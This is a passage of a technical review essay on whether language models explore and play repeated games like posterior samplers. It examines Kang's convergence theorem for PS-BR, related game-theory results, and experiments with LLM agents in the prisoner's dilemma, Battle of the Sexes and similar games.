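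The best evidence on the other side comes from *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), which had three models choose among three options with meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5". Their exploration was often close to that of UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated reward of little-tried options. With noiseless rewards, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about 15% of the maximum possible, the same as UCB. This is an easy test, since trying each option once reveals which is best, but the models did at least try each one.

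When the labels were misleading, with the worst option called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's loss rose to between 71% and 90%, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo 3.1's loss was 100% in one version, meaning it chose the worst option in every round. Gemini was mostly unaffected by these labels, but its loss reached 56% when clothing descriptions pointed to the wrong item.

Starting with "Highest" is compatible with the claim, because labels are evidence and a posterior sampler with a sensible prior would also start there. But it would stay there for the whole game only if its prior gave almost no probability to the label being misleading. The models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, even though the differences between options were the same. A Bayesian who expected rewards around zero might do that, because a loss makes the untried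 options look better by comparison. Austin and colleagues' data can't rule out such priors, but anyone defending the claim has to add each one after the fact.

Models might also explore too little because their beliefs are overconfident, rather than because of how they sample from those beliefs. The biochemical study offers some support for this, since its models' beliefs moved too far in response to the first data. But this explanation would defend only the claim about sampling, and behaving as a posterior sampler also requires accurate updating. It also does not fit the finding that models chose familiar candidates even when they meant to explore.

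Stronger models than these have come out since, and they may explore better. But the trend with reasoning does little to support the claim that posterior sampling is the natural decision procedure of language models. Where reasoning improved exploration, it did so by making models more deliberate about what they did not know, and a model that plans its experiments this way is moving towards the Bayes-adaptive policy.

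## When posterior samplers reach Nash equilibrium in repeated games

In the exploration problems, the environment followed fixed rules while the agent learned about it. In a repeated game, the opponent may be learning too, so each player has to predict an opponent who acts on predictions about that player. Kang's main theorem covers this case, extending Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem from exact best responders to posterior samplers.

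### Equilibrium among exact best responders

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players know their own payoffs but not one another's strategies. If no player's prior rules out what actually happens, their play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from play in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The condition on the prior is called a grain of truth. In its strong form, each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. In its weak form, called absolute continuity, each player gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies, including events about the infinite future. The strong form implies the weak one, because a player who gives the actual strategies a probability of 1% gives every event at least 1% of its true probability.

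Even the weak form is hard to satisfy. Suppose an opponent cooperates at random in 60% of rounds, and a player's prior is spread evenly over all frequencies from 0% to 100%. The player's forecast for the next round will approach 60%. But the condition fails, because the event "the long-run frequency is exactly 60%" is certain to happen and has a prior probability of zero. Absolute continuity is therefore sufficient for good short-run forecasts but not necessary.

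When the condition holds, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the player's forecasts of the whole future eventually merge with the true probabilities. The player doesn't have to learn what would have happened had it acted differently. Two players might cooperate forever because each expects the other to retaliate against a defection, and neither ever finds out whether the other would. Their play is still the same as in an equilibrium where both would retaliate.

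The theorem would be false without the word "approximate". Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also come to resemble an exact equilibrium, and Levy (2015) proved in *Limits to Rational Learning* that it need not. Play can stay so different from each exact equilibrium that some set of infinite histories has probability one under the actual play and probability zero under that equilibrium.

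### Why learning and best response can conflict

Kalai and Lehrer took the grain of truth as given. John Nachbar asked whether players could have such beliefs in the first place, and published a first negative answer in 1997. He generalised it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), a working paper that appeared as an article in 2005. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together:

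- Learnability: each player can learn to predict any opponent strategy in some set.
- Consistency: the players' own best responses belong to the sets that their opponents can learn.
- Diversity: the sets are rich enough to include certain variations on the strategies in them.

Matching pennies shows why the conflict arises. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player's best response to its beliefs is a deterministic rule that turns past play into a next move. The second player could then use a slight variation on that rule to compute the first player's next move and show the opposite. If the first player could learn to predict this opponent, it would eventually start matching the opponent's coin. But the coins differ in every round by construction, so a sufficiently diverse set of opponents contains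 one that the first player cannot learn to predict.

Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, got round this for many games by showing that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. For example, in matching pennies, a player must take seriously the possibility of an opponent who always does the opposite of what the player does, because that strategy wins. In a coordination game, where both players want to make the same choice, the strategy would be self-defeating, so the player need not be able to learn it.

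Some games remain out of reach even so. Norman's name for them is MM*, and Kang excludes them too. The definition compares two payoffs from a single round:

- φ is the lowest payoff the opponents can hold a player to if the player responds as well as possible to their actions, which may be random.
- Φ* is the highest payoff a player can secure by openly committing to one action, if the opponents then choose their best responses and break ties against the player.

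A game is MM* if Φ* is less than φ for every player. In matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, φ is 0, but a player who commits to heads always loses, so Φ* is −1. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, Φ* and φ are both 0, so the game is not MM* and is allowed.

Kang's informal description of the condition, that it excludes games without a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), is too broad. Suppose an employer wants to inspect only if a worker shirks, and the worker wants to shirk only if there is no inspection. This game has no pure equilibrium, but an employer who openly commits to inspecting gets the worker to work. If this leaves the employer better off than facing a worker who always shirks, the game is not MM*, so the condition does not exclude it. No step in Kang's convergence proof uses the condition, but it is relevant to whether the proof's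 other assumptions can hold at the same time.

### Kang's proof for samplers

Kang keeps Bayesian updating but does not require exact best responses. Players' plans only have to eventually become nearly optimal, given their beliefs, in the situations that actually arise. The argument that posterior samplers reach equilibrium has four steps.

**Beliefs merge with the truth on the path of play.** This follows from the grain of truth, exactly as for Kalai and Lehrer's players. Kang measures the distance between a forecast and the truth as

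d = Σ 2^(−t) × (largest error in the probability of any event in the next t rounds),

where the sum runs over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Errors about the distant future therefore count for very little.

**The posterior probability of hypotheses that would lead to the wrong plan goes to zero.** An exact best responder needs only accurate forecasts, but a sampler needs more because it acts on one hypothesis at a time, and two hypotheses can agree about everything that will happen yet have different best plans. Kang therefore assumes that each player has a finite menu of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy. Two hypotheses are equivalent at some point in the game if every plan the player could follow from there would earn the same against both. Kang also assumes that β, the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that are not equivalent to the truth, goes to zero.

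Kang gives several ways to verify this assumption. If every strategy on the menu is deterministic, a single unexpected move eliminates a hypothesis. If strategies are random but depend only on the last few rounds, the assumption holds as long as play keeps returning to some situation where the hypothesis and the truth predict different frequencies. Suppose the true strategy cooperates 60% of the time in such a situation and the hypothesis predicts 40%. Each occurrence then reduces the log odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.081 on average. If the situation arises in half of all rounds, the hypothesis becomes a hundred times less likely after about 114 rounds.

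**The loss from sampling is at most 2β.** Payoffs from the rest of the game are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and M is the highest payoff available against the true strategy.

- Under its own beliefs, the sampler has a probability of 1 − β of drawing a hypothesis equivalent to the truth, and a probability of 1 − β of facing one. It therefore earns at least (1 − β)² × M.
- No plan can earn more than (1 − β) × M + β.
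- The difference is β + β(1 − β) × M, which is at most 2β.

Kang's sharper alternative to the bound based on the disagreement probability limits the loss to at most 0.1 when β is 5%. If the discount factor is 0.75, this loss is 40% of the range of payoffs in a single round.

**Play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.** By now each player's plan is nearly optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are nearly right about what will happen, though they may still be wrong about what would happen after a deviation. Kang, following Norman, constructs an equilibrium in which everyone plays as before, but if one player deviates, the others respond as that player expected. Each player's original plan was nearly optimal given those expectations, so the player has little to gain by deviating. Since nobody deviates, changing the responses to deviations doesn't affect play.

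This construction is exact when forecasts are perfect. For small forecast errors, Kang uses a limiting argument over a finite number of rounds and ignores later rounds because discounting makes their payoffs negligible. With a discount factor of 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof needs to cover only the next 16 rounds.

The final theorem is that for any tolerance ε, with probability 1, there is a time after which the rest of the game stays within ε of play in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof gives no estimate of how long this takes, because its limiting argument shows that some level of forecast accuracy is enough without finding that level. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

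### Players who look one round ahead

Players may not need to plan for the whole future if the aim is only to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. Kang proves two weaker results of this kind.

The one-step version of PS-BR draws a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, predicts that strategy's next move, and chooses the best response for the current round only. Hypotheses now count as equivalent if they give every action the same expected payoff in this round. If the posterior probability of all hypotheses not equivalent to the opponent's true strategy goes to zero, the players' choices eventually form an approximate equilibrium of the single-round game. The loss against the opponent's true behaviour is at most β rather than 2β, because only the sampler's own draw can be wrong.

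This result is trivial in the prisoner's dilemma, because one-step players defect from the start whatever they believe. The theorem is more informative in a coordination game, where a player's best choice depends on what the other player chooses.

The predict-then-choose prompt in Kang's experiments, called social chain of thought (SCoT), comes from a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues. Kang analyses a deterministic version, in which the player always predicts the most probable move and picks a best response to it. If every player does this, nobody's next move is random, and the probability each player assigns to the true next move approaches 1. Once that probability passes 50%, the prediction is correct in every later round. From then on, the players are in an exact equilibrium of the single-round game. This result requires only the grain of truth, not a finite menu.

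The same theorem, applied to matching pennies, shows how demanding the grain-of-truth condition is. If two deterministic players both learned to predict each other, they would have to reach a pure equilibrium, but matching pennies has none. At least one of them must therefore fail to learn, whatever its prior.

The deterministic version also differs from a language model that predicts at temperature 1. Kang's appendix treats a randomly drawn prediction as one-step PS-BR, but the two are not the same when the opponent's strategy is random. In Kang's coordination game, a player earns 10 if both choose J, 7 if both choose F, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the player knows that the opponent chooses J 60% of the time. A PS-BR player then has only one hypothesis to draw, and the best response to it is always J, which earns 6 on average. A player who instead samples the opponent's next move and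 responds to that chooses F 40% of the time and earns 4.72 on average. The loss comes from sampling an observation instead of a hypothesis, and it persists even when the player knows the opponent's strategy exactly.

### Unknown payoffs

Kang also extends the main theorem to players who don't know their own payoffs. After each round, a player sees everyone's actions and its own noisy reward, which no other player sees. It keeps a second menu, of possible payoff tables, and uses its rewards to update their probabilities. PS-BR now draws one opponent strategy and one payoff table, then plays the plan that would be best if both were correct.

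Write α for the posterior probability of opponent strategies that are not equivalent to the truth, and δ for the corresponding probability of payoff tables. The loss is then at most

2α + 4δ.

Applying the argument for 2β to both draws together gives a limit of 2α + 2δ when plans are valued using the player's average beliefs about its payoffs. Switching to the true payoffs can change the value of each plan by up to δ, so comparing two plans adds another 2δ. The total is 2α + 4δ, or 0.3 when α and δ are both 5%.

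Rewards can distinguish the right table from a wrong one only if the two differ on outcomes that keep occurring. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and a table is wrong about some outcome by half a standard deviation. Each occurrence of that outcome then lowers the natural logarithm of the table's odds relative to the right one by 0.125 on average, so it takes about 37 occurrences to reduce those odds by a factor of 100.

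Kang writes that a player needs to learn its payoffs only at the outcomes that play reaches. The formal assumption is stricter, because two payoff tables are equivalent only if they give the same value to every plan, including plans that would leave the current path. Suppose two players have settled into cooperation. A table that is wrong only about the reward for betraying a cooperator gives the wrong value to a plan that defects, so it isn't equivalent to the true table. But steady cooperation never produces evidence against it. If the payoff of each outcome is separately uncertain in the menu, the menu contains tables like this one, and δ doesn't go to zero.

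### An opponent who also samples

Kang correctly points out that an opponent who learns still has a fixed strategy. A strategy is a rule for how likely a player is to take each action after any history, and the opponent's prior, updating rule and decision rule together determine that. This answers a common objection to theorems of this kind, which is that learning players keep changing their behavior. But it also means that each player must include the other's entire learning process among the strategies it considers possible.

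Kang's menu for the prisoner's dilemma has eight strategies, all deterministic. One is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Another always defects, and the remaining six repeat a fixed pattern, such as alternating between cooperation and defection.

Suppose two samplers with this menu face each other, each starting with equal probability on all eight strategies. Cooperation is the best response to grim trigger if the players care enough about the future. Defection is the best response to the other seven, because the player's actions don't affect them. Each sampler therefore cooperates in the first round with probability 1/8. No strategy on the menu randomises, so neither player's menu includes the strategy that player is facing.

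The most likely outcome, with a probability of 77%, is that both defect in the first round. Each then has only two hypotheses left, both of which call for defection, so they defect from then on. They reach an equilibrium, but Kang's theorem doesn't explain it, because one of its assumptions is false.

Adding the sampler to the set of hypotheses doesn't obviously help. If both players add a sampler with eight hypotheses as their ninth, they become samplers with nine hypotheses, which behave differently, so the added hypothesis no longer describes either player.

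A favourable prior makes the mismatch much less harmful. If each player starts with 99% on grim trigger and divides the rest evenly, there is about a 96% chance that both cooperate through the first four rounds. If they do, they will have ruled out every pattern on the menu and will keep cooperating. But neither follows the strategy the other attributes to it. If one defected in round ten, the other would have no hypothesis left that allowed for it, so Bayes' rule would give no posterior to draw from. Whether that player retaliated would depend on the fallback its designer had built in.

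An earlier version of Kang's paper prevented such dead ends by requiring every strategy on the menu to give every action at least a small minimum probability. But the opponent's true strategy also has to be on the menu, so the opponent would have to make random mistakes at some minimum rate. The revised version drops the minimum probability. Its appendix proves that the menus satisfy the assumptions when the opponent follows one fixed cooperative strategy, such as grim trigger, but does not prove this for an opponent that uses PS-BR.

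### Changing plans every round

Kang's convergence result for PS-BR also requires the player to carry out the plan it selects. The algorithm in the paper instead draws a new opponent strategy in every round, finds the best plan against it, and takes only the first action of that plan.

The paper's prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference this can make. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other loses 5. Suppose the discount factor is 0.75, and a player assigns probability 0.2 to the opponent always cooperating and 0.8 to the opponent playing grim trigger.

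Cooperating forever earns 3 / (1 − 0.75) = 12 against either opponent. Defecting forever earns 5 / (1 − 0.75) = 20 against the unconditional cooperator, but against grim trigger it earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If p is the probability that the opponent is the unconditional cooperator, defecting has an expected payoff of 5 + 15p, so the exact rule cooperates whenever p is below 7/15, or about 0.47. The player therefore cooperates when p is 0.2. Both opponents always cooperate with a cooperator, so the player never learns which one it faces, p stays at 0.2, and it keeps cooperating.

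A sampler that redraws every round has a 20% chance each time of drawing the unconditional cooperator and defecting. The probability that it is still cooperating after ten rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it faces a copy of itself, the probability that both are still cooperating is about 1%.

The table compares four ways of playing by their total discounted payoff.

| Player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against grim trigger | Expected under the player's beliefs |
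|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates (the exact rule) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Always defects | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Draws once and keeps the plan | 13.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| Redraws every round | 16 | 8.5 | 10 |

Redrawing raises the expected loss from 0.8 to 2. A sampler that keeps its plan will probably cooperate forever, in which case it never learns which opponent it faces. If the opponent is grim trigger, β stays at 0.2 and the bound on the loss never falls. A sampler that redraws does learn which opponent it faces, because it eventually defects and sees what happens. Against grim trigger, this leaves both players defecting forever. This is a Nash equilibrium, as the theorem requires, but each player earns 0 per round when they could have kept earning 3.

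Redrawing does little harm if the evidence identifies the opponent. Once β has fallen to 0.1%, the chance of a bad draw in the next 16 rounds is under 2%, and later rounds carry little weight. Redrawing causes trouble when hypotheses differ only in how the opponent would respond to something the player never does. Stable cooperation creates this situation because a threat that deters defection never has to be carried out.

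In the appendix, Kang deals with the problem by leaving "always cooperate" off the menu, along with any other strategy that would look the same as grim trigger as long as both players cooperate. Every wrong hypothesis that remains predicts a defection within four rounds, so a cooperative opponent soon disproves it. Kang limits the claim to these short menus and notes that the simulations may use broader ones.

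The restriction is a drawback because unconditional cooperation is one of the first hypotheses a sensible player would consider, especially about a language model that has cooperated in nearly every round. An exact best responder doesn't need this restriction, because it can keep both hypotheses and still cooperate. So the classical theorem covers this menu but the theorem for samplers doesn't, even though Kang aimed to make the theory of learning in games less demanding.

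### Hypotheses rich enough to include the players

Researchers in the theory of general AI agents took the opposite approach to the grain of truth problem: they looked for a set of strategies rich enough to include the strategies of players who reason about that set.

The set of all computable strategies, those a computer program can carry out, isn't rich enough, because a Bayesian who considers all of them and responds optimally isn't itself computable. Two such players would each fall outside the set the other considers, much like the samplers with eight hypotheses.

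*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solved this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a randomized program is likely to output, even if that program consults the same oracle. Such questions can lead to paradox if, for example, a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50% and then does the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

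The set of strategies that a program can carry out with such an oracle includes those of optimal Bayesian players who reason about that set. These players therefore have a grain of truth about one another. If they know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, they either both cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

If the players don't know the game, exact Bayesian optimisation is no longer enough, because it can explore too little. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that players who all use Thompson sampling over this set converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero.

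Random draws are therefore a source of error in Kang's theorem, and that error has to disappear before players can reach equilibrium, whereas in the theorem for unknown games the draws are the reason players learn enough to get there. The Thompson sampler in the second theorem also follows each policy for a long stretch before it draws again. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a sampler that kept each plan for 16 rounds would still defect eventually, but it would cooperate for 64 rounds on average first, compared with four for a sampler that redrew every round. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike points out that the theorem doesn't imply cooperation between two Thompson samplers, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and that the outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

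Nobody could build the oracle, so we can learn little from these results about how fast or how well a practical agent would learn. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings the results somewhat closer to what a computer could do. It constructs a set of strategies that has the same property for any computable game, including games with several moves per round. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have. The set includes Thompson-sampling versions of the optimal strategies, and these again converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium when the players don't know the game.

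In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), each agent predicts a universe that includes itself. If an agent's prior doesn't rule out the true universe, its predictions of its own and others' behaviour eventually become accurate and mutually consistent. These agents choose best responses or plan a fixed number of steps ahead, so the result is not about posterior sampling.

Embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about which universe they live in. In the example of the prize and the frog, this was a mistake, because the agent's choice had no connection with where the prize was. But if two players run the same program, one player's action is evidence about the other's. An agent that reasons this way could cooperate with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma without any threat of retaliation, even in a single round. Nash equilibrium excludes this, because it requires that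 neither player could gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. Two copies of the same language model are close to this situation, so an equilibrium between independent players, which is the target of these theorems, may not be the right standard for them.

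## Repeated-game experiments with language models

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open reasoning model. Two fresh copies of the model played each other in five repeated games, choosing simultaneously and communicating only through their moves. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, for an average of 203 rounds. Kang ran each combination of game and decision rule 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200, so each score covers 220 rounds.

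### Five games and three decision rules

Each game has a cooperative path, a pattern of play that benefits the players as a group and that they can sustain as an equilibrium if they care enough about the future.

| Game | Cooperative path | Equilibrium of a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Both choose the same option, either a fixed one or by taking turns | Both choose the same option |
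| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Promo | Two brands take turns running a promotion | Both run promotions |
| Samaritan | The helper helps and the recipient works | The helper helps and the recipient shirks |
| Lemons | The seller offers high quality and the buyer buys | The seller offers low quality and the buyer refuses |

In every game except Battle of the Sexes, cooperation requires a player to give up payoff in the current round. The seller in Lemons, for example, earns 3 from a high-quality sale and 4 from a low-quality one. Honest selling earns the seller more over time only because the buyer stops buying for three rounds after a low-quality purchase.

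Kang compared three decision rules: direct choice, in which the model picks its next action with its reasoning mode switched off; SCoT, the predict-then-choose prompt; and PS-BR. All three prompts contained the rules, the record of play and a list of possible strategies. In the tests of cooperation, they also included an instruction to "strongly expect" the opponent to follow the cooperative strategy.

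### How the scaffold chooses a move

The PS-BR scaffold goes through these steps in every round:

1. The program gives the model the rules, the record of play from the opponent's side, and the menu of opponent strategies. The model answers with the name of one strategy and nothing else.
2. For every strategy on the agent's own list, the program simulates several continuations of the game against the named opponent strategy and averages the discounted payoffs.
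3. The agent makes the move that the best-scoring strategy prescribes for this round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative strategy responds to exploitation by defecting for three rounds, then forgives. Suppose the model names this strategy and the program discounts each round by a factor of 0.75. Constant cooperation is worth 12. Constant defection earns 5, then nothing for three rounds, then 5 again, and so on, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.75⁴) = 7.3, so the program cooperates. The program makes this comparison without the model and only has to choose a good plan from its list.

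Kang does not compare the strategy names the model gives with a calculated posterior, and there are reasons to expect a mismatch. The prompt includes a warning that the opponent's strategy may have changed and an instruction to weigh recent rounds more heavily. Bayes' rule would not give recent rounds extra weight for the fixed strategies on the menu. The instruction to "strongly expect" one strategy also sets a prior of unknown strength.

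If a call to the model fails, the program draws a strategy using a likelihood formula instead. The formula gives a move that contradicts a strategy a probability of one in a million instead of zero. This prevents every strategy from being ruled out, but it makes the fallback differ from exact updating on a menu of deterministic strategies.

Kang's proof does not cover these runs exactly, because its cooperative strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and Lemons never forgive.

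### Results when players know the payoffs

Kang first counted how often the players' moves matched either a single-round equilibrium or the cooperative path. Every combination scored 100% except direct choice in Lemons, which scored 0%.

This is an easy test, since two players tossing coins would score 50% in every game except Promo. In Samaritan, helping is the helper's best action whatever the recipient does. The helper helps in both accepted outcomes, so the recipient's choices cannot affect the score. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection counts as a complete success.

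The 0% in Lemons is more informative than the scores of 100%. In every scored round, either the seller offered high-quality goods that the buyer refused, or the buyer bought low-quality ones. One player lost a point each time and could have avoided the loss by changing its own action. A posterior sampler that had learned from 190 rounds of play would not keep making these mistakes.

Kang then counted only moves on the cooperative path named in the prompt. PS-BR scored 100% in Battle of the Sexes, Promo and Lemons. It scored 99.5% in the prisoner's dilemma and Samaritan, missing one round out of 220 in each. Direct choice and SCoT scored 0% in all five games.

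Most of these zeros for SCoT follow from the prompt, which asks the model to compare its possible outcomes and choose the best action for "this round". A player who considers only the current round always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, and the same comparison leads the seller in Lemons to cheat, the recipient in Samaritan to shirk and both brands in Promo to run promotions. The zeros therefore show that the model can make this comparison, but they are weak evidence about whether it could plan further ahead.

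The zeros in Battle of the Sexes have a different meaning, because players can coordinate perfectly without following the named path. One player earns 10 and the other earns 7 whenever they choose the same option, so a pair that stays on one option every round earns as much in total as a pair that takes turns, but splits it less equally.

Kang describes the test of cooperation as one of "target-path implementation conditional on favorable beliefs", which is fair because the prompt names the cooperative strategy and tells the agent to expect it. Given that information, the scaffold can sustain cooperation for 200 rounds. This is useful to engineers because the same information was not enough to make the model cooperate when it chose its actions directly.

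The result provides much less support for posterior sampling itself. A model that ignored the record and always repeated the name in the prompt would also lead the program to cooperate in every round. So would a scaffold that computed the full posterior and played an exact best response to it, if the posterior strongly favoured the strategy named in the prompt. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could name the wrong strategy in the prompt, or have the agent face opponents that follow other strategies on the menu, and check whether the model's answers follow the evidence.

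The experiments also do not show that models naturally choose by posterior sampling, because under direct choice the model did not keep to the cooperative path. A model that sampled a strategy but planned only one round ahead would also defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but such short-range planning cannot explain the result in Lemons. However, Kang's argument is about reasoning agents, and direct choice was tested only with the model's reasoning switched off.

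Kang's design also includes matched games with a fixed end, which could show whether cooperation depends on the prospect of future rounds. But the reported scores cover only the games with a random end.

### Results when players have to learn the payoffs

In a third experiment, Kang removed the payoff table from the prompt, so each player had to learn its payoffs from its own noisy rewards. The results table shows the percentage of scored rounds that matched any accepted equilibrium outcome and the percentage on the cooperative path.

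| Game | Any: direct | Any: SCoT | Any: PS-BR | Path: direct | Path: SCoT | Path: PS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promo | 100 | 70.9 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 | 60.0 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

PS-BR again did far better on the cooperative path, but it had better information. For each outcome, the program used nine possible average payoffs, evenly spaced from two standard deviations of the noise below the true value to two above it. If all nine start out equally likely, their average equals the true payoff before the first reward arrives. The nine values give 6,561 possible payoff tables in the games with four outcomes and about 387 million in Promo, though the program can update each outcome separately.

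A program also handled the updating for PS-BR. The printed prompts for direct choice and SCoT list past actions but no rewards. If Kang used them as printed, those two methods had no information about payoffs, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model learns payoffs.

The language model may have had an even smaller role in this version of PS-BR. According to Kang's appendix, either the model or the likelihood formula could choose the opponent's strategy in this experiment. With the formula, the agent would not call a language model at all.

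The way PS-BR draws payoffs may explain why it left the path more often. Suppose the noise in the prisoner's dilemma has a standard deviation of 1. A player that has rarely defected might draw a payoff table in which exploiting a cooperator yields 7 instead of 5 and mutual defection yields 2 instead of 0. Constant defection then appears worth 15.3, more than the 12 from cooperation, so the player defects. Its reward is evidence against the mistaken table, so such errors should become rarer. Kang also expects slower convergence when players have to learn their payoffs.

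The averages do not show whether play was converging. A score of 75% could mean that 15 of the 20 pairs had settled on the path, or that every pair kept leaving it. If 15 pairs had settled, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pairs that settle would be about 51% to 91%.

Direct choice in Lemons rose from 0% to 94.5% when the payoff table was removed, which is odd because a player that worked out its move from the payoffs should not do better without them. The change suggests that the model's unaided choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

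### Predicting a partner and still not coordinating

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, introduced social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting to fix GPT-4's failure to coordinate. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched the partner in only half the rounds and earned 50 points, compared with the 85 it would have earned by matching in every round. Changing the labels, the payoffs or the cover story did not get it to alternate.

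GPT-4 failed to alternate with its partner even though it could predict the partner's moves. When asked for the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the prompt described a game between two other players. An agent that acted on these predictions would have alternated, whether it maximised expected payoff or sampled a hypothesis about the partner, so GPT-4's failure was in turning its beliefs into actions.

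With SCoT, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5 and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds, which is worth 71 points. But when two copies of GPT-4 using SCoT played each other, both chose player 1's preferred option in all ten rounds instead of taking turns. If the path Kang named for this game was turn-taking, similar behaviour would explain how SCoT could coordinate in every scored round and still score 0% on that path.

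In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and cooperated in every later round. Constant defection is the equilibrium in a game with a known end, so this is not a mistake there. GPT-4 did cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 did not change its behaviour when Akata and colleagues varied the probability that the game would continue, which is a more direct sign of poor planning. The benefit of cooperating with an opponent who retaliates depends on that probability, so an agent that planned against a sampled strategy should respond to it. However, GPT-4 is long obsolete, and newer models may plan better.

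SCoT also helped with human partners. In one experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of both games against GPT-4, with or without SCoT. In Battle of the Sexes, people's average score was 0.74 points higher with SCoT (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the players coordinated more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly differ. People were also more likely to think they were playing another person when the model used SCoT.

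### Scaffolds that do not sample

Other researchers have built scaffolds that infer what an opponent is doing and then respond, without drawing from a posterior. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, have GPT-4o write its own hypotheses about the opponent, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". In each round, the model predicts the next move under each of the three best hypotheses, and the program updates each hypothesis's score V by

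V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on hypotheses that score at least 0.7. If several do, it goes with the prediction that most of them share. The method also reviews past decisions for regret and adjusts the agent's strategy.

These scores behave differently from posterior probabilities. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to pass 0.7, and a single error lowers even a perfect score to 0.4. If the opponent cooperates at random in 60% of rounds, the best possible predictions are right 60% of the time, so the true hypothesis scores around 0.2 and passes 0.7 only after a lucky run of correct predictions. Bayes' rule would steadily favour the true hypothesis. The scoring rule suits opponents that are predictable or that switch between simple patterns.

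The experiments covered 10 rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and 30 rounds of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. Each result is an average of only five simulations. The scaffold did best in rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, and did well in Battle of the Sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned the most against three of the six opponents, and GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt earned the most against the other three.

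An earlier version that predicted the opponent but did not review its own strategy got stuck in mutual defection against tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. SCoT has the same weakness. In this version of the game, constant defection against tit for tat earns 28 points over ten rounds, while constant cooperation earns 54.

Liu and colleagues credit the review of past decisions with restoring cooperation. But their regret formula compares each move with the best reply to what the opponent did in that round, so cooperating with a cooperator has a regret of 4 and defecting always has a regret of 0. The formula alone would push the agent towards defection, so the improvement probably came from GPT-4o's reasoning about the record.

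*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, presents a method for repeated negotiation that uses something closer to an average over past behaviour. It adapts smooth fictitious play, in which a player tracks how often the opponent has taken each action and plays a slightly randomised best response to those frequencies. An auxiliary language model learns from the record of past play to imitate the opponent's average behaviour. The agent generates several candidate moves, simulates each against the imitator and picks the one that does best. In two kinds of negotiation game, the agent improved significantly over repeated interaction compared with various alternatives.

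The agent does not need a list of strategies, which makes the method easier to use in open-ended conversation. But an imitator that tracks only average behaviour can miss a pattern. In Battle of the Sexes, an imitator that knew only how often the alternating partner chose each option would predict 50% for both. The best response to that prediction is to choose one's own favourite every time, as GPT-4 did. An imitator that also considered the order of moves could avoid this.

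### Reasoning about others or following a trend

All these methods rely on a model's ability to learn from the record of play. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, asked whether models that do better with a record are reasoning about other players or merely extending a trend. In each of six rounds, 50 agents running on GPT-5 decided whether to join a public project. Staying out paid nothing, while joining paid

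own value + β × number of participants − price.

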